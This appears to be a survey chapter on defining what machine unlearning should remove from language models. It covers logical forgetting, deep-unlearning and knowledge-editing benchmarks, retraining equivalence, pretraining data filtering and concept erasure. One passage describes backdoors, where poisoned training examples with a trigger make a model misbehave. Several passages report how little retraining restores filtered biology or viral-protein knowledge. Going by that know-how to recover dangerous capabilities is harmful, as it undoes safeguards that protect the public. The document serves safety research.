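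Forgetting a term can also remove too little. If a theory contains the sentences "John is a student", "Sue is a student" and "John is not Sue", then after forgetting "John" it still follows that some student other than Sue exists. Eiter and Kern-Isberner describe this as anonymisation. They recall that Immanuel Kant, after dismissing his servant Martin Lampe, wrote in a notebook that the name Lampe must be completely forgotten. Logical forgetting would have removed the name but left Kant with the knowledge that he had employed a servant for many years. Similarly, forgetting "Stephen King" leaves the information that someone wrote *Carrie* and used the pen name Richard Bachman, which is enough to identify him.

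### Rebuilding a term from the ones that remain

Forgetting a term achieves little if the remaining vocabulary can express the same thing. The Dutch logician Evert Beth proved a theorem about when this is possible in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". Van Benthem (2026) explains the theorem in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy*. Let $T$ be a theory with a term $P$ and remaining vocabulary $L$.

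- $T$ defines $P$ implicitly if any two situations that fit $T$, contain the same objects and agree on everything in $L$ must also agree on what $P$ applies to.
- $T$ defines $P$ explicitly if there is a formula $\varphi$, written only in $L$, such that $T$ implies $\forall x\,(Px \leftrightarrow \varphi(x))$.

Beth proved that if a first-order theory defines a term implicitly, it also defines it explicitly. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Beth definability theorem* compares implicit definition to an equation with only one real solution, such as $x^3 = 8$, which determines $x$ without giving its value explicitly.

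Suppose $T$ includes the sentence that a mother is a female parent. Then who is female and who is whose parent determine who is a mother. Forgetting "mother" deletes the word, but "female parent" still picks out the same people. A user who types in the definition gets back everything $T$ implied about mothers, because replacing "mother" with "female parent" in every sentence of $T$ produces sentences that follow from $T$ and don't contain the forgotten word, so they survive.

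If $T$ had included only the weaker sentence that mothers are parents, two families could have matched on all the other terms and still differed on who was a mother. Finding such a pair, which logicians call Padoa's method, shows that a term isn't definable from the rest. Beth arrived at his theorem by thinking about this method. Forgetting a term that isn't definable from the rest loses something that the remaining vocabulary can't replace.

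Names work the same way, which is why descriptions caused trouble for atomism. If a theory implies that only King wrote *Carrie*, then "the person who wrote *Carrie*" defines the name "King".

The theorem suggests that a complex concept is hard to remove while its parts stay in the model. "Biology that could help someone make a weapon" combines ideas about biology, usefulness and weapons, all of which a developer wants to keep. If what the model retains determines which pieces of biology fall under the concept, then a definition exists and the developer has removed only a label. To remove more, they would have to damage the parts or the facts connecting them, which other knowledge also depends on. However, the theorem guarantees only that a definition exists, and nobody may ever find a very long one. The theorem also concerns what a theory can express, which is different from the ability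 to carry out a procedure.

### Camila Flores's child

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, turned the problem of the three premises into an experiment. They invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, wrote 48 rules about families, and trained four language models on the facts. One fact is that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. By one of the rules, this follows from two other facts, that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and that he is Camila's husband. A model "deeply unlearns" a fact if the fact can no longer be derived, using the rules, from the facts the model retains.

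Most facts have several derivations, and the premises may have derivations of their own, so removing one fact can mean removing more than ten. Wu and colleagues searched for minimal sets, meaning sets of facts whose removal is enough but would not be if any one of them were kept. For over half the facts, they found between 6 and 17 minimal sets. These are the counterpart of AGM's remainders, and there is again no logical reason to prefer one. They therefore scored each method against whichever minimal set it came closest to removing. They called the share of that set that the model lost "recall", and the share of all other facts that it kept "accuracy".

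Four methods were tested on 55 target facts, one at a time. Gradient ascent could remove a target itself without much damage, but no method averaged 80% on both recall and accuracy. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 came closest, with 75% recall when accuracy was held to at least 80%, and 77% accuracy when recall was held to at least 80%. Removing a target damaged facts about other family relationships more than facts about birthplaces and jobs.

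Some of the rules are weaker than logical implications. The rule about Camila would count any child of a woman's husband as hers, which is wrong for stepchildren. An outsider who extracted both premises could make a good guess about who Wyatt's mother is but couldn't prove it. A privacy request would presumably cover good guesses too, but then its scope depends on how good a guess has to be to count.

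### The cheapest way to cut every path

Later work has moved from invented families to what larger models already know. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, used relationships from the Harry Potter books. A model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still know that both are children of Arthur and Molly. Their method, DUMIC, looks for such paths by questioning the model, and also by decoding names from its internal activity that its answers leave out. A second model checks whether each path really supports the target. DUMIC then chooses the cheapest set of facts $C$ that breaks every path it has found:

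$$C^* \in \arg\min_{C} \sum_{t \in C} u(t)$$

The penalty for removing fact $t$ is $u(t)$, the model's confidence in it, so DUMIC favors removing facts with lower confidence. Confidence is a rough substitute for entrenchment, because Gärdenfors ranked beliefs by their usefulness, and a model can have high confidence in a trivial fact.

The researchers removed 100 facts from each of two models, using several unlearning methods. The table gives the results for gradient ascent. "Support broken" is the average degree to which the model lost the paths leading to a target, where 1 means it lost them all. "Nearby facts" is the share of other facts about related characters for which the model's answer stayed the same.

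| What the developer removes | Qwen3.5-27B: support broken | Qwen3.5-27B: nearby facts | Gemma4-31B: support broken | Gemma4-31B: nearby facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.799 | 88.5% | 0.552 | 88.8% |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.963 | 70.7% | 1.000 | 0% |
| Targets and the cheapest cut | 0.926 | 74.5% | 0.690 | 90.5% |

Gemma's perfect score in the middle row means little, because the model's answers changed on every nearby fact, not just the supporting ones. Its score on a reasoning test also fell to zero, although its score on a general-knowledge test barely changed. The minimum cut avoided the collapse in reasoning but left much of the support in place. On Qwen, it did only slightly less damage than removing everything.

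The top row is the hardest to reconcile with logic. Deleting a conclusion should leave its premises alone, yet on Qwen it broke most of the support. Some of the targets may have been premises for others, but that can't explain why, under a lighter form of training that adjusts far fewer parameters, removing only the targets raised Qwen's confidence in the supporting facts for three of the five methods.

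DUMIC also depends on finding the paths. Its search found at least one valid path for 93% of the targets on Gemma and 96% on Qwen, but on Gemma it found only about half as many paths as the researchers got from a map of the books' relationships. When they raised the number of targets on Qwen from 50 to 200, the average score for broken support fell from 0.99 to 0.73. This score measures only whether the model retains the premises, not whether it would combine them.

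### From premises to consequences

Deep unlearning works backwards from a fact to its premises. Researchers who edit models by replacing one fact with another have to consider what follows from the new fact. If a developer changes Ben's mother from Anna to Dora, the grandmother of Ben's child Carl should change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, called these further changes ripple effects and built a benchmark for them, RippleEdits. The leading editing methods often failed to update the related facts to match the new one. In the AGM model, someone who adopts a new belief first withdraws whatever implies its opposite and then adds the new belief, but an edit that changes a single answer skips the withdrawal.

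*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes ripple effects mainly to correlations among the model's internal representations, so they need not follow logical implications. Researchers have since pursued both ideas. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) cites ChainEdit, which spreads an edit along chains of logical rules, and work by Baser and colleagues that predicts ripple effects from entanglement.

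*Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tested whether unlearning a fact also removes its rewordings and consequences. Its benchmark, UGBench, covers 13 methods and two models. A model made to forget that Prince Charles's son is Prince William should also fail when the question is rephrased, when Charles is called "Charles Philip Arthur George", when the model is asked who William's father is, and when it is asked for the birthday of Charles's son. The methods consistently failed to generalise. The models could still produce paraphrases of the forgotten answers, and traces of the facts remained in their middle layers.

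The birthday question tests something different from the others, because a model can lose the link between Charles and William and still retain William's birth date. Contraction gives no reason to remove that date. Charles also has another son, so a model could answer correctly with Harry's birthday. The indirect questions in SUITE are a better check because they ask for the forgotten fact itself.

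### Models are not belief sets

The AGM model assumes that a thinker believes everything that follows from their beliefs. Nobody does, and the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed reading a belief set as what someone is committed to believing. A language model may likewise contain the facts of who Camila's husband is and who Wyatt's father is without connecting the two. But a user can connect them, and Wu and colleagues had such a user in mind. For removal, deductive closure is therefore more useful as a standard for what someone could infer with the model's help than as a description of what the model has already inferred. That person also has premises of their own, which no developer can delete. Models can sometimes connect such facts themselves, even when the facts are scattered across many training documents.

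Inconsistency is harder to deal with because, in classical logic, a contradiction implies every sentence. If a model affirms something in one wording and denies it in another, and we count both answers as beliefs, its beliefs imply everything, including whatever the developer has just removed. Wu and colleagues' rules contain no negation, so a contradiction can't have this effect. Models also violate the AGM condition that equivalent sentences be treated the same way. "Charles is William's father" and "William is Charles's son" express the same relationship, but a model can lose one and keep the other.

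Degrees of belief suit models better than lists of sentences do. If someone is 95% sure of each of the three premises about Anna, the chance that at least one is false is at most 15%, so they should be at least 85% sure that Anna is Carl's grandmother. They can't coherently lower that figure to 10% without losing confidence in a premise. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase et al., 2024) applies this kind of standard to edited models by comparing them with a rational agent who updates probabilities by Bayes' rule. It lists 12 open problems, some of which concern whether language models have beliefs to edit. A model might be less like a rational agent than like a database, or like a simulator that can play many agents. If it is a simulator, one of its characters might give up the belief that Anna is Carl's grandmother while another keeps it.

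## Identifying the target by its training data

A developer can identify the target by selecting documents from the training corpus, without settling what the model believes or what its words mean. The target is then the effect of those documents on the model. This is the classic definition of machine unlearning, and it has a clear standard of success, which is to match a model trained from scratch without those documents.

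### The model that never saw the documents

Let $D$ be the training data, $F$ the forget set, and $R$ everything in $D$ that isn't in $F$. Training involves chance, because the starting weights and the order of the documents are random, so two runs on the same data produce different models. The standard therefore compares the range of models that each procedure could produce. Let $\Theta_R$ be a model trained on $R$ alone, and $\Theta'$ the model that results from unlearning $F$. As Yoon and colleagues define it, exact retraining equivalence requires

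$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the probability distribution over possible models. Developers can rarely achieve this with a large model, so most work asks only that the two distributions be close:

$$\text{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\, \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \leq \tau$$

Dist can compare the models' weights or their answers to a range of prompts, and $\tau$ is the gap that the developer will tolerate. One popular measure comes from differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting how much any single record can affect a result. For every set $S$ of possible models, it requires

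$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta$$

and the same with $\Theta'$ and $\Theta_R$ swapped.

Suppose $S$ is the set of models that name *Carrie* as Stephen King's first novel, and that 20% of models retrained without King's own books would be in $S$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.01, unlearning must produce a model in $S$ between 17% and 23% of the time. A procedure fails this test if its models never name *Carrie* or always do.

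By this criterion, two requests have the same target if they list the same documents, whatever the requesters had in mind. The criterion individuates the influence of the chosen documents, which can be much larger or smaller than a concept.

### Skills that came from the documents

Yoon and colleagues use the term "derived capability" for a skill or habit that a model gains from the forget set and that extends beyond the examples in it. Suppose a developer trains a model, without permission, on worked mathematics solutions that another company's model wrote, and the developer's model gets better at mathematics in general. If the developer later has to unlearn the solutions, stopping the model from answering those particular problems is easy. But if a model retrained without the solutions would be worse at mathematics, unlearning must also make this model worse at it.

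Poisoned data is a clearer case. An attacker adds a few examples to the training data so that the model misbehaves when its input contains a certain trigger. Removing the examples' influence means removing this misbehaviour, whether or not the model can still recite the examples. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove it.

The argument follows directly from the definition, and they accept that its consequences can be uncomfortable, since the documents someone wants deleted may have taught the model things its users value. Keeping the mathematical skill may be sensible, but they call that suppression or editing.

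The same skill could be part of the target in one model and not in another, depending on the rest of the corpus. If the remaining documents include enough textbooks, a model retrained without the forget set may be just as good at mathematics, and then the skill should stay. Checking this requires a retrained model, and retraining a large one is often too expensive. Yoon and colleagues suggest using the best available stand-in, such as a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the forget set, and stating what the stand-in leaves out.

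### Untraining and unlearning

People who want to remove a dangerous skill from a model usually have only some examples of it, but they want to remove the whole skill. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) defines untraining as removing the influence of the examples in the forget set, as in the formulas above, and unlearning as removing everything the model learned from examples of that kind. If $F_{\text{full}}$ is every example of the behaviour in the training data $D$, and $F$ is the part the developer has collected, unlearning should produce a model indistinguishable from one trained on $D$ without $F_{\text{full}}$.

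This almost reverses the vocabulary of Yoon and colleagues, who use "unlearning" only for what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. Both papers separate the same two aims but name them differently, so readers have to check which aim "unlearning" refers to in a given paper.

A shape classifier illustrates the difference between untraining and unlearning. The forget set contains two circles and a star, and the rest of the training data has many circles but few stars. After untraining, the model still gets the two circles right, because it can learn about circles from the remaining data, but it gets the star wrong. After unlearning, it should get all circles and stars wrong.

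How much untraining changes depends on how far the model memorised each example. The usual measure compares models trained with and without it:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D \setminus \{i\})}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

Here $x_i$ is the example, $y_i$ is its label and $f$ is the trained model. A photo of a cat labelled "chair" scores high, because no model would call that cat a chair unless it had trained on the photo. An ordinary photo of a cat scores close to zero. If every example in the forget set has a low score and little influence on other examples, the correct way to untrain them is to leave the model unchanged, which is not what someone who asked for cats to be removed would expect.

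The definition of unlearning fits such requests better, but it depends on $F_{\text{full}}$, which the collected examples don't determine. Two circles and a star could stand for circles and stars, for all shapes, or for small shapes. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge this. They also exclude general capabilities such as detecting edges in an image, which a model may pick up from so many kinds of example that no natural set of documents corresponds to them. So although their definition refers to training data, a developer has to individuate the concept before applying the definition.

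### Documents that share their facts

Documents also overlap. If a newspaper and Wikipedia both report the same earthquake, deleting the newspaper's article should remove its wording from the model but not the facts about the earthquake. *DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests this. It contains five documents about 120 invented professors, each written in a different style, such as an interview or a feature story. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and each document also covers twelve who appear in no other.

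The researchers trained a model on all five documents and then used nine methods to unlearn one of them. They also trained a reference model on the other four. The table gives results for four of the methods, scored from 0 to 100 by how closely the model's answers overlap with the correct ones. Task arithmetic, the only new one of the four, applies gradient ascent to the most memorised passages and subtracts the weight changes that training on the document produces.

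| Model | Facts only in the deleted document | Facts in all five documents | Facts only in the kept documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all five | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 |
| Retrained on the other four | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 |
| Representation misdirection | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 27.5 | 33.5 | 50.7 |

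None of the nine methods came close to the retrained model. Jeung and colleagues stopped each one once its score in the last column fell below 70, so some damage there was inevitable. Most methods damaged the shared facts even more, which the stopping rule doesn't explain. A likelier reason is that the shared facts were also in the deleted document, so training against the document also trained the model against them.

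The second row matters more for individuation because it shows what perfect deletion achieves. Suppose one of the sixty shared professors wants her details removed and names the only document she knows about. A developer who deletes it perfectly will have removed almost nothing about her. The same deletion is a complete success for the document's publisher. Yoon and colleagues accept this consequence, writing that a correctly unlearned model should still be able to give the information if it also appears in data that the developer may keep.

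### Requests that don't match what the model learned

People who make a request can rarely see the training data, and they can't see which parts of it the model retained. *Confess What You Know* tests incomplete requests, as described in the first section, and also requests that include things the model never learned. For each invented author, the model had learned five facts that the request included and five that it left out, and there were five more facts that the model had never seen. The paper measured the average probability that the model gave to the words of the correct answer, which started close to 1 for everything the model had learned.

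After 60 steps of gradient ascent on the learned facts in the request, this probability had fallen to 0.31 for those facts, compared with 0.62 for the omitted facts and 0.66 for facts about authors whom nobody had asked to remove. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the never-learned facts added to the request, the additional damage was mostly to learned facts outside the request. The learned facts in the request ended at 0.29, hardly lower than before, but the omitted facts fell to 0.38 and facts about the other authors to 0.41.

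The paper explains this with an approximation. One step of gradient ascent on a forget set $F$ changes the model's loss (its prediction error) on some other set $E$ by about

$$\Delta \text{loss}(E) \approx \eta\, \langle g_F, g_E \rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step and each $g$ is the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss on that set fastest. If the two directions are similar, an update that harms one set harms the other. For facts that the model had memorised, the direction had little in common with the direction for retained facts. For facts it had never learned, the overlap was much larger, presumably because there was no specific memory to attack.

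Under retraining equivalence, removing these facts should leave the model unchanged, because it never learned them. Gradient ascent changed it a good deal, so a careless removal request can do harm even when there is nothing to remove.

The paper's remedy is to ask the model what it knows about the person, break the answers into single facts, and discard any that the model doesn't repeat consistently. Even so, 54% of the resulting forget set in its tests consisted of facts the model had never learned, compared with 68% for the method used in *RWKU* and 91% for question-and-answer pairs written by free recall.

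This remedy also changes the criterion, so that a claim counts as memorised if the model reliably states it, even if it is false. The procedure doesn't show which document the model learned it from. The paper argues that someone asking for privacy cares about what the model will disclose, and that tests for whether a text was in a large model's training data do little better than chance. Both points seem right, but they are reasons to individuate the target by the model's behaviour instead of by its training data.

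### Which documents are about a person?

A privacy request names a person, so someone has to decide which documents it covers. European lawyers have worked on a similar problem for years. The GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", and what that includes depends largely on how one reads "relating to".

In a 2007 joint opinion, the European data protection authorities listed three ways information can relate to a person: by its content, purpose or result. The price of a house is information about the house, but it also relates to the owner if an official uses it to work out the owner's taxes.

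The Court of Justice of the European Union adopted a similar test in 2017, in a case brought by Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant who wanted to see his marked exam script. The court held that his answers and the examiner's comments both related to him, and that the comments also related to the examiner. The same court had set a limit in 2014, when it held that the legal analysis in a residence permit file was not itself personal data, although the facts about the applicant in it were. In 2025 it held that a personal opinion relates to the person who expresses it, and that data with the names replaced by codes may be personal data only for someone who can reverse the codes.

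This reading makes it harder to compile a forget set in two ways. First, one document can relate to several people. A review of *Carrie* relates to King through its content and to the reviewer because it expresses their opinion. Second, whether a document relates to someone can depend on how people use it, which a search of the text can't reveal. A search for King's name would find most reviews of his novels but not a record of a house price that relates to him only through its use.

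The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applied the definition to AI models in an opinion of December 2024. It said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous and that regulators must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training data, either directly from the model or by asking it questions. Regulators must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. The training data still determines whom the test protects, but whether a model passes depends on what people can extract from it.

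### Leaving documents out before training

A developer who filters a corpus before training gets the "retrained" model directly. Retraining equivalence holds exactly for the excluded documents, so any failure must come from the choice of documents. Filtering is therefore the best test of whether documents are a good way to define a target.

In the largest open test on a dangerous subject, O'Brien and colleagues built a biology filter from terms in 24,453 scientific documents on the subject and applied it to the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The strict version removed every document with two or more of the terms, which amounted to 9.36% of the documents in a final training stage that used more specialised text. In a milder version, a small language model read the flagged documents from that stage and decided which to remove, which lowered the share to 4.96%. Filtering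 used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The filtered models did much worse on questions about the subject and no worse on general tests. These effects lasted longer than those of treating a model after training. The researchers trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the missing kind of text in 10,000 steps, and report that the filtering withstood more than ten times as much of this training as earlier safeguards had. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back, but it quickly undid the main alternative, a method that scrambles the model's internal activity on dangerous topics.

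When the prompt included a passage containing the missing information, the filtered models could still use it to do well on the same kind of question. Filtering also doesn't seem to work for every target. Other researchers had found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering suits precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness. If they are right, documents are a good way to individuate a target only when few of them teach it.

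One of their failed experiments also shows that a document's content only loosely predicts its effect on the model. They had a language model rewrite the dangerous documents with false information and added the results to the training data, hoping to confuse the filtered models further, but this often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that the text made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

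They said that they took the subject's boundary from an existing benchmark rather than deciding it themselves. Companies reveal less about their filtering. According to O'Brien and colleagues, several leading developers had mentioned by 2025 that they filtered their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result.

### Fragments inside other documents

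The document may be the wrong unit for identifying the target in training data. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on English documents, but some of them contained a sentence or two of French, and the model learned basic French from those sentences. To keep French out by removing documents, a developer would also have to discard a lot of English text.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They wanted to remove the model's knowledge of medicine but keep its knowledge of biology. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, they replaced those tokens with a blank marker. They compared both versions with removing whole documents, in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters.

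For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing tokens harmed knowledge of biology less than removing whole documents did. The largest model trained with blanked-out tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The filtered models did about as well as guessing on two medical exams.

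Filtering smaller units of text wastes less data, but someone still has to decide which tokens are medical. Rathi and Radford counted anatomy, genetics and virology exams as medicine in their tests. Another developer could reasonably have counted all three as biology, which the model was supposed to retain.

### Biology with and without its neighbours

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of drawing such a boundary. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to keep it from learning biology. A weak filter removed only the articles that Wikipedia's own classifier labelled as biology, about 3.7% of the text. A strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

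The strict filter made the model worse at predicting biology, so the model must have been learning some biology from articles in neighbouring subjects. But the filter also removed a lot of medicine and chemistry that had nothing to do with biology. Even the weak filter made the model slightly worse at those subjects, so the model had also been learning about them from biology articles.

Their own method, selective gradient masking, keeps all the articles and controls where the model stores what it learns from them. As in the Wikipedia models of Wybitul and colleagues, it reserves a few components in each layer for biology. After training, the researchers set these components to zero.

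The method removed more biology than the strict filter did, while preserving more of the neighbouring subjects. It did slow general learning, by the equivalent of 5% or 6% of the computing power. The researchers then trained each model on biology again, until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained without any filter:

| Method | Biology text needed to recover |
|---|---|
| Representation misdirection, after training | 13 million tokens |
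| Weak filter (biology only) | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter (biology and neighbours) | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

The wider filter bought little extra resistance. It removed three more subject areas, and an attacker needed only 8% more text.

Masking helps because it still works when some labels are missing. Shilov and colleagues showed this with a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the target. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The part of the model that remained after the reserved components were removed had learned about as much Spanish from this text as an ordinary model would from one million tokens. Once the reserved components had started to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish mostly changed those components rather than the rest of the model.

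Masking's success is odd by the standard of retraining equivalence, because the masked model knew less biology than the weakly filtered model, which is exactly the model that never saw the labelled biology articles. Masking had removed the influence of passages that nobody had put in the forget set, which is closer to what Triantafillou and colleagues mean by unlearning. However, the models were tiny and the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text, so the result may not carry over to dangerous skills in large models.

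*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) moves further from the idea of a model that never saw the data. It argues that any filter only estimates which texts teach the target, so the model will still learn some of it. Glarou and Jaggi therefore removed the most medical fifth of their corpus and, every fifty training steps, ran one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. A model of about a billion parameters trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after document filtering alone and 0.23 million after token filtering. General abilities suffered little, though biology suffered somewhat more than it did from filtering alone. Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used in training, so an attacker with the right documents would not be delayed for long.

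### What a model can work out from the documents that remain

A filter reads one document at a time, so it can't find a fact that no single document states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on texts that gave only the distances between known cities and a city identified by a code number. The models could then, though unreliably, name the city as Paris and answer questions about it without writing out any reasoning. Smaller models did worse on complicated patterns. Someone trying to hide the city's identity by searching the data for "Paris" would have found nothing to delete.

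Such a filter meets the standard of retraining equivalence, because it removed every document that stated the fact. The model learned the fact from documents that the developer chose to keep. The developer could add those to the forget set, but each is harmless by itself, and the model may have learned where other cities are by combining them.

Newer work on biological models shows something similar on a larger scale, but the target is general patterns rather than a single hidden fact. Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data, and the developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* tests how well such exclusions work by training models on data filtered under nested definitions of the target. The widest definition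 covered all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms. Narrower ones covered only viral proteins, only those from viruses that infect eukaryotes, or only those from viruses that infect humans.

The researchers then tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations on viral proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, those trained on the full dataset improved by 0.196 on a correlation scale. Those trained without viral proteins improved by 0.071, over a third as much. Viral and non-viral proteins follow many of the same rules, which the models could learn from the proteins that remained.

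The damage was also uneven. In the largest model, removing all viral proteins lowered the correlation by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. In a separate test of predicting missing parts of proteins, the exclusion tended to hurt most where the unfiltered model had been strongest, so there may have been little knowledge of influenza to remove. Either way, leaving out every virus in the database would have done very little for a developer worried about influenza.

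The exclusion was also easy to reverse. Further training on the missing proteins raised the largest model's performance to that of the unfiltered model, using at most about $80 of computing time.

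## Identifying the target by features inside the model

A developer who defines the target by documents, facts or premises has to decide where it ends. If a trained model contained a distinct unit for Stephen King or for virology, the developer could find that unit and use it to set the boundary instead. Some researchers start from a concept that people have labelled and find the part of the model's internal activity that corresponds to the labels. Others first break the activity into units and then work out what each unit represents.

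### Erasing a labelled concept

When a language model reads a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Linear concept erasure treats this list as a point $X$ and the concept as a label $Z$, for instance 1 for text about biology and −1 for other text. A linear predictor guesses $Z$ from a weighted sum of the numbers. The concept counts as erased if no linear predictor beats one that ignores the activations and always makes the same guess. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that this condition holds exactly when

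$$\text{Cov}(X, Z) = 0$$

In other words, the average point must be the same for biology text as for other text.

One direction of the proof is short. A linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output at the group's average point, so if both groups have the same average point, the predictor's average output is the same for both. With any convex measure of error, which includes the usual ones, replacing varied guesses with their average can't increase the expected error. Always guessing that average therefore does at least as well as the predictor.

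Many edits would make the averages equal. LEACE is the linear edit (strictly, an affine one, since it can also add a constant) that moves the activations least, measured by mean squared distance:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}} W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

Here $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, and $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is the covariance between activations and labels. The projection $P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}$ keeps only the part of the rescaled activations that varies with the label. $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from $x$.

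Belrose and colleagues give an example with two numbers per text. The first number is unrelated to the label, and the second is the first plus the label. The table compares LEACE with the simpler edit of setting the second number to zero:

| Label | Original point | Second number set to zero | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
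| −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The original averages are (0, 1) for one label and (0, −1) for the other, and both edits bring them to (0, 0). Setting the second number to zero moves the points by a mean squared distance of 2, while LEACE moves them by 1 because it keeps the part of the second number that came from the first number.

On real models, LEACE erases its specified target precisely. The researchers used it to remove gender from the representations of short biographies in BERT, an older language model from Google. Linear predictors could then only guess the person's gender, while their accuracy at predicting profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The researchers also erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of several larger models. In a Llama model with seven billion parameters, this raised prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing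 the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69, so the model had been relying on the information that LEACE removed. But parts of speech are a very broad target, and the researchers wanted to see tests on much narrower concepts.

People set the concept's boundary when they label the data, before LEACE runs. For example, someone has to decide whether an article about brewing counts as biology. A different decision changes $\Sigma_{XZ}$ and therefore the direction that LEACE removes.

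### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

Labels also bring in whatever is correlated with them. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, studied chest X-rays that hospitals might share as lists of numbers produced by an image model. Recipients should be able to detect a collapsed lung but not a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Doctors often treat collapsed lungs with chest tubes, so the two are correlated in the data.

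The researchers proved that linear erasure then faces a conflict. Let $Z$ be 1 for patients with a tube and 0 for those without, and let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ be the shares of those two groups who have a collapsed lung. Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average points for patients with and without a collapsed lung. Suppose that among patients with the same diagnosis, the average point doesn't depend on whether they have a tube. Then

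$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=0] = (\pi_1 - \pi_0)(m_1 - m_0)$$

LEACE makes the left side zero. If the average point depended only on the diagnosis, $m_1$ and $m_0$ would then have to be equal, since $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ differ, and a linear predictor could no longer detect collapsed lungs. If it can still detect them, the average point must differ between patients with and without a tube who have the same diagnosis. In the experiments, LEACE made diagnosis less accurate, and tubes remained detectable within each diagnosis group.

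A variant that equalises the averages separately for each diagnosis recovered most of the lost accuracy, with about as much leakage within the groups as LEACE. By design, it leaves in whatever the diagnosis itself reveals about tubes. The hospital has to decide whether that information should be removed too, because the activations can't settle the question.

LEACE can also leave a concept detectable by nonlinear predictors. Suppose biology texts have activations at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and other texts at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing, but multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for every biology text and −1 for every other text. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can block all nonlinear predictors without severely damaging the activations, unless they know in detail how the data was generated.

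### Dictionaries of features

Sparse autoencoders don't need labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a dictionary of directions, using only a few directions at a time:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly the autoencoder uses it for the input. Training minimises the error in rebuilding $x$ plus a penalty for using many directions at once. Researchers call each direction, together with the rule for when it is active, a latent. They read the texts on which a latent is active and give it a label, such as "Albert Einstein". If the dictionary listed all the model's own features, a developer could look up the target and delete it.

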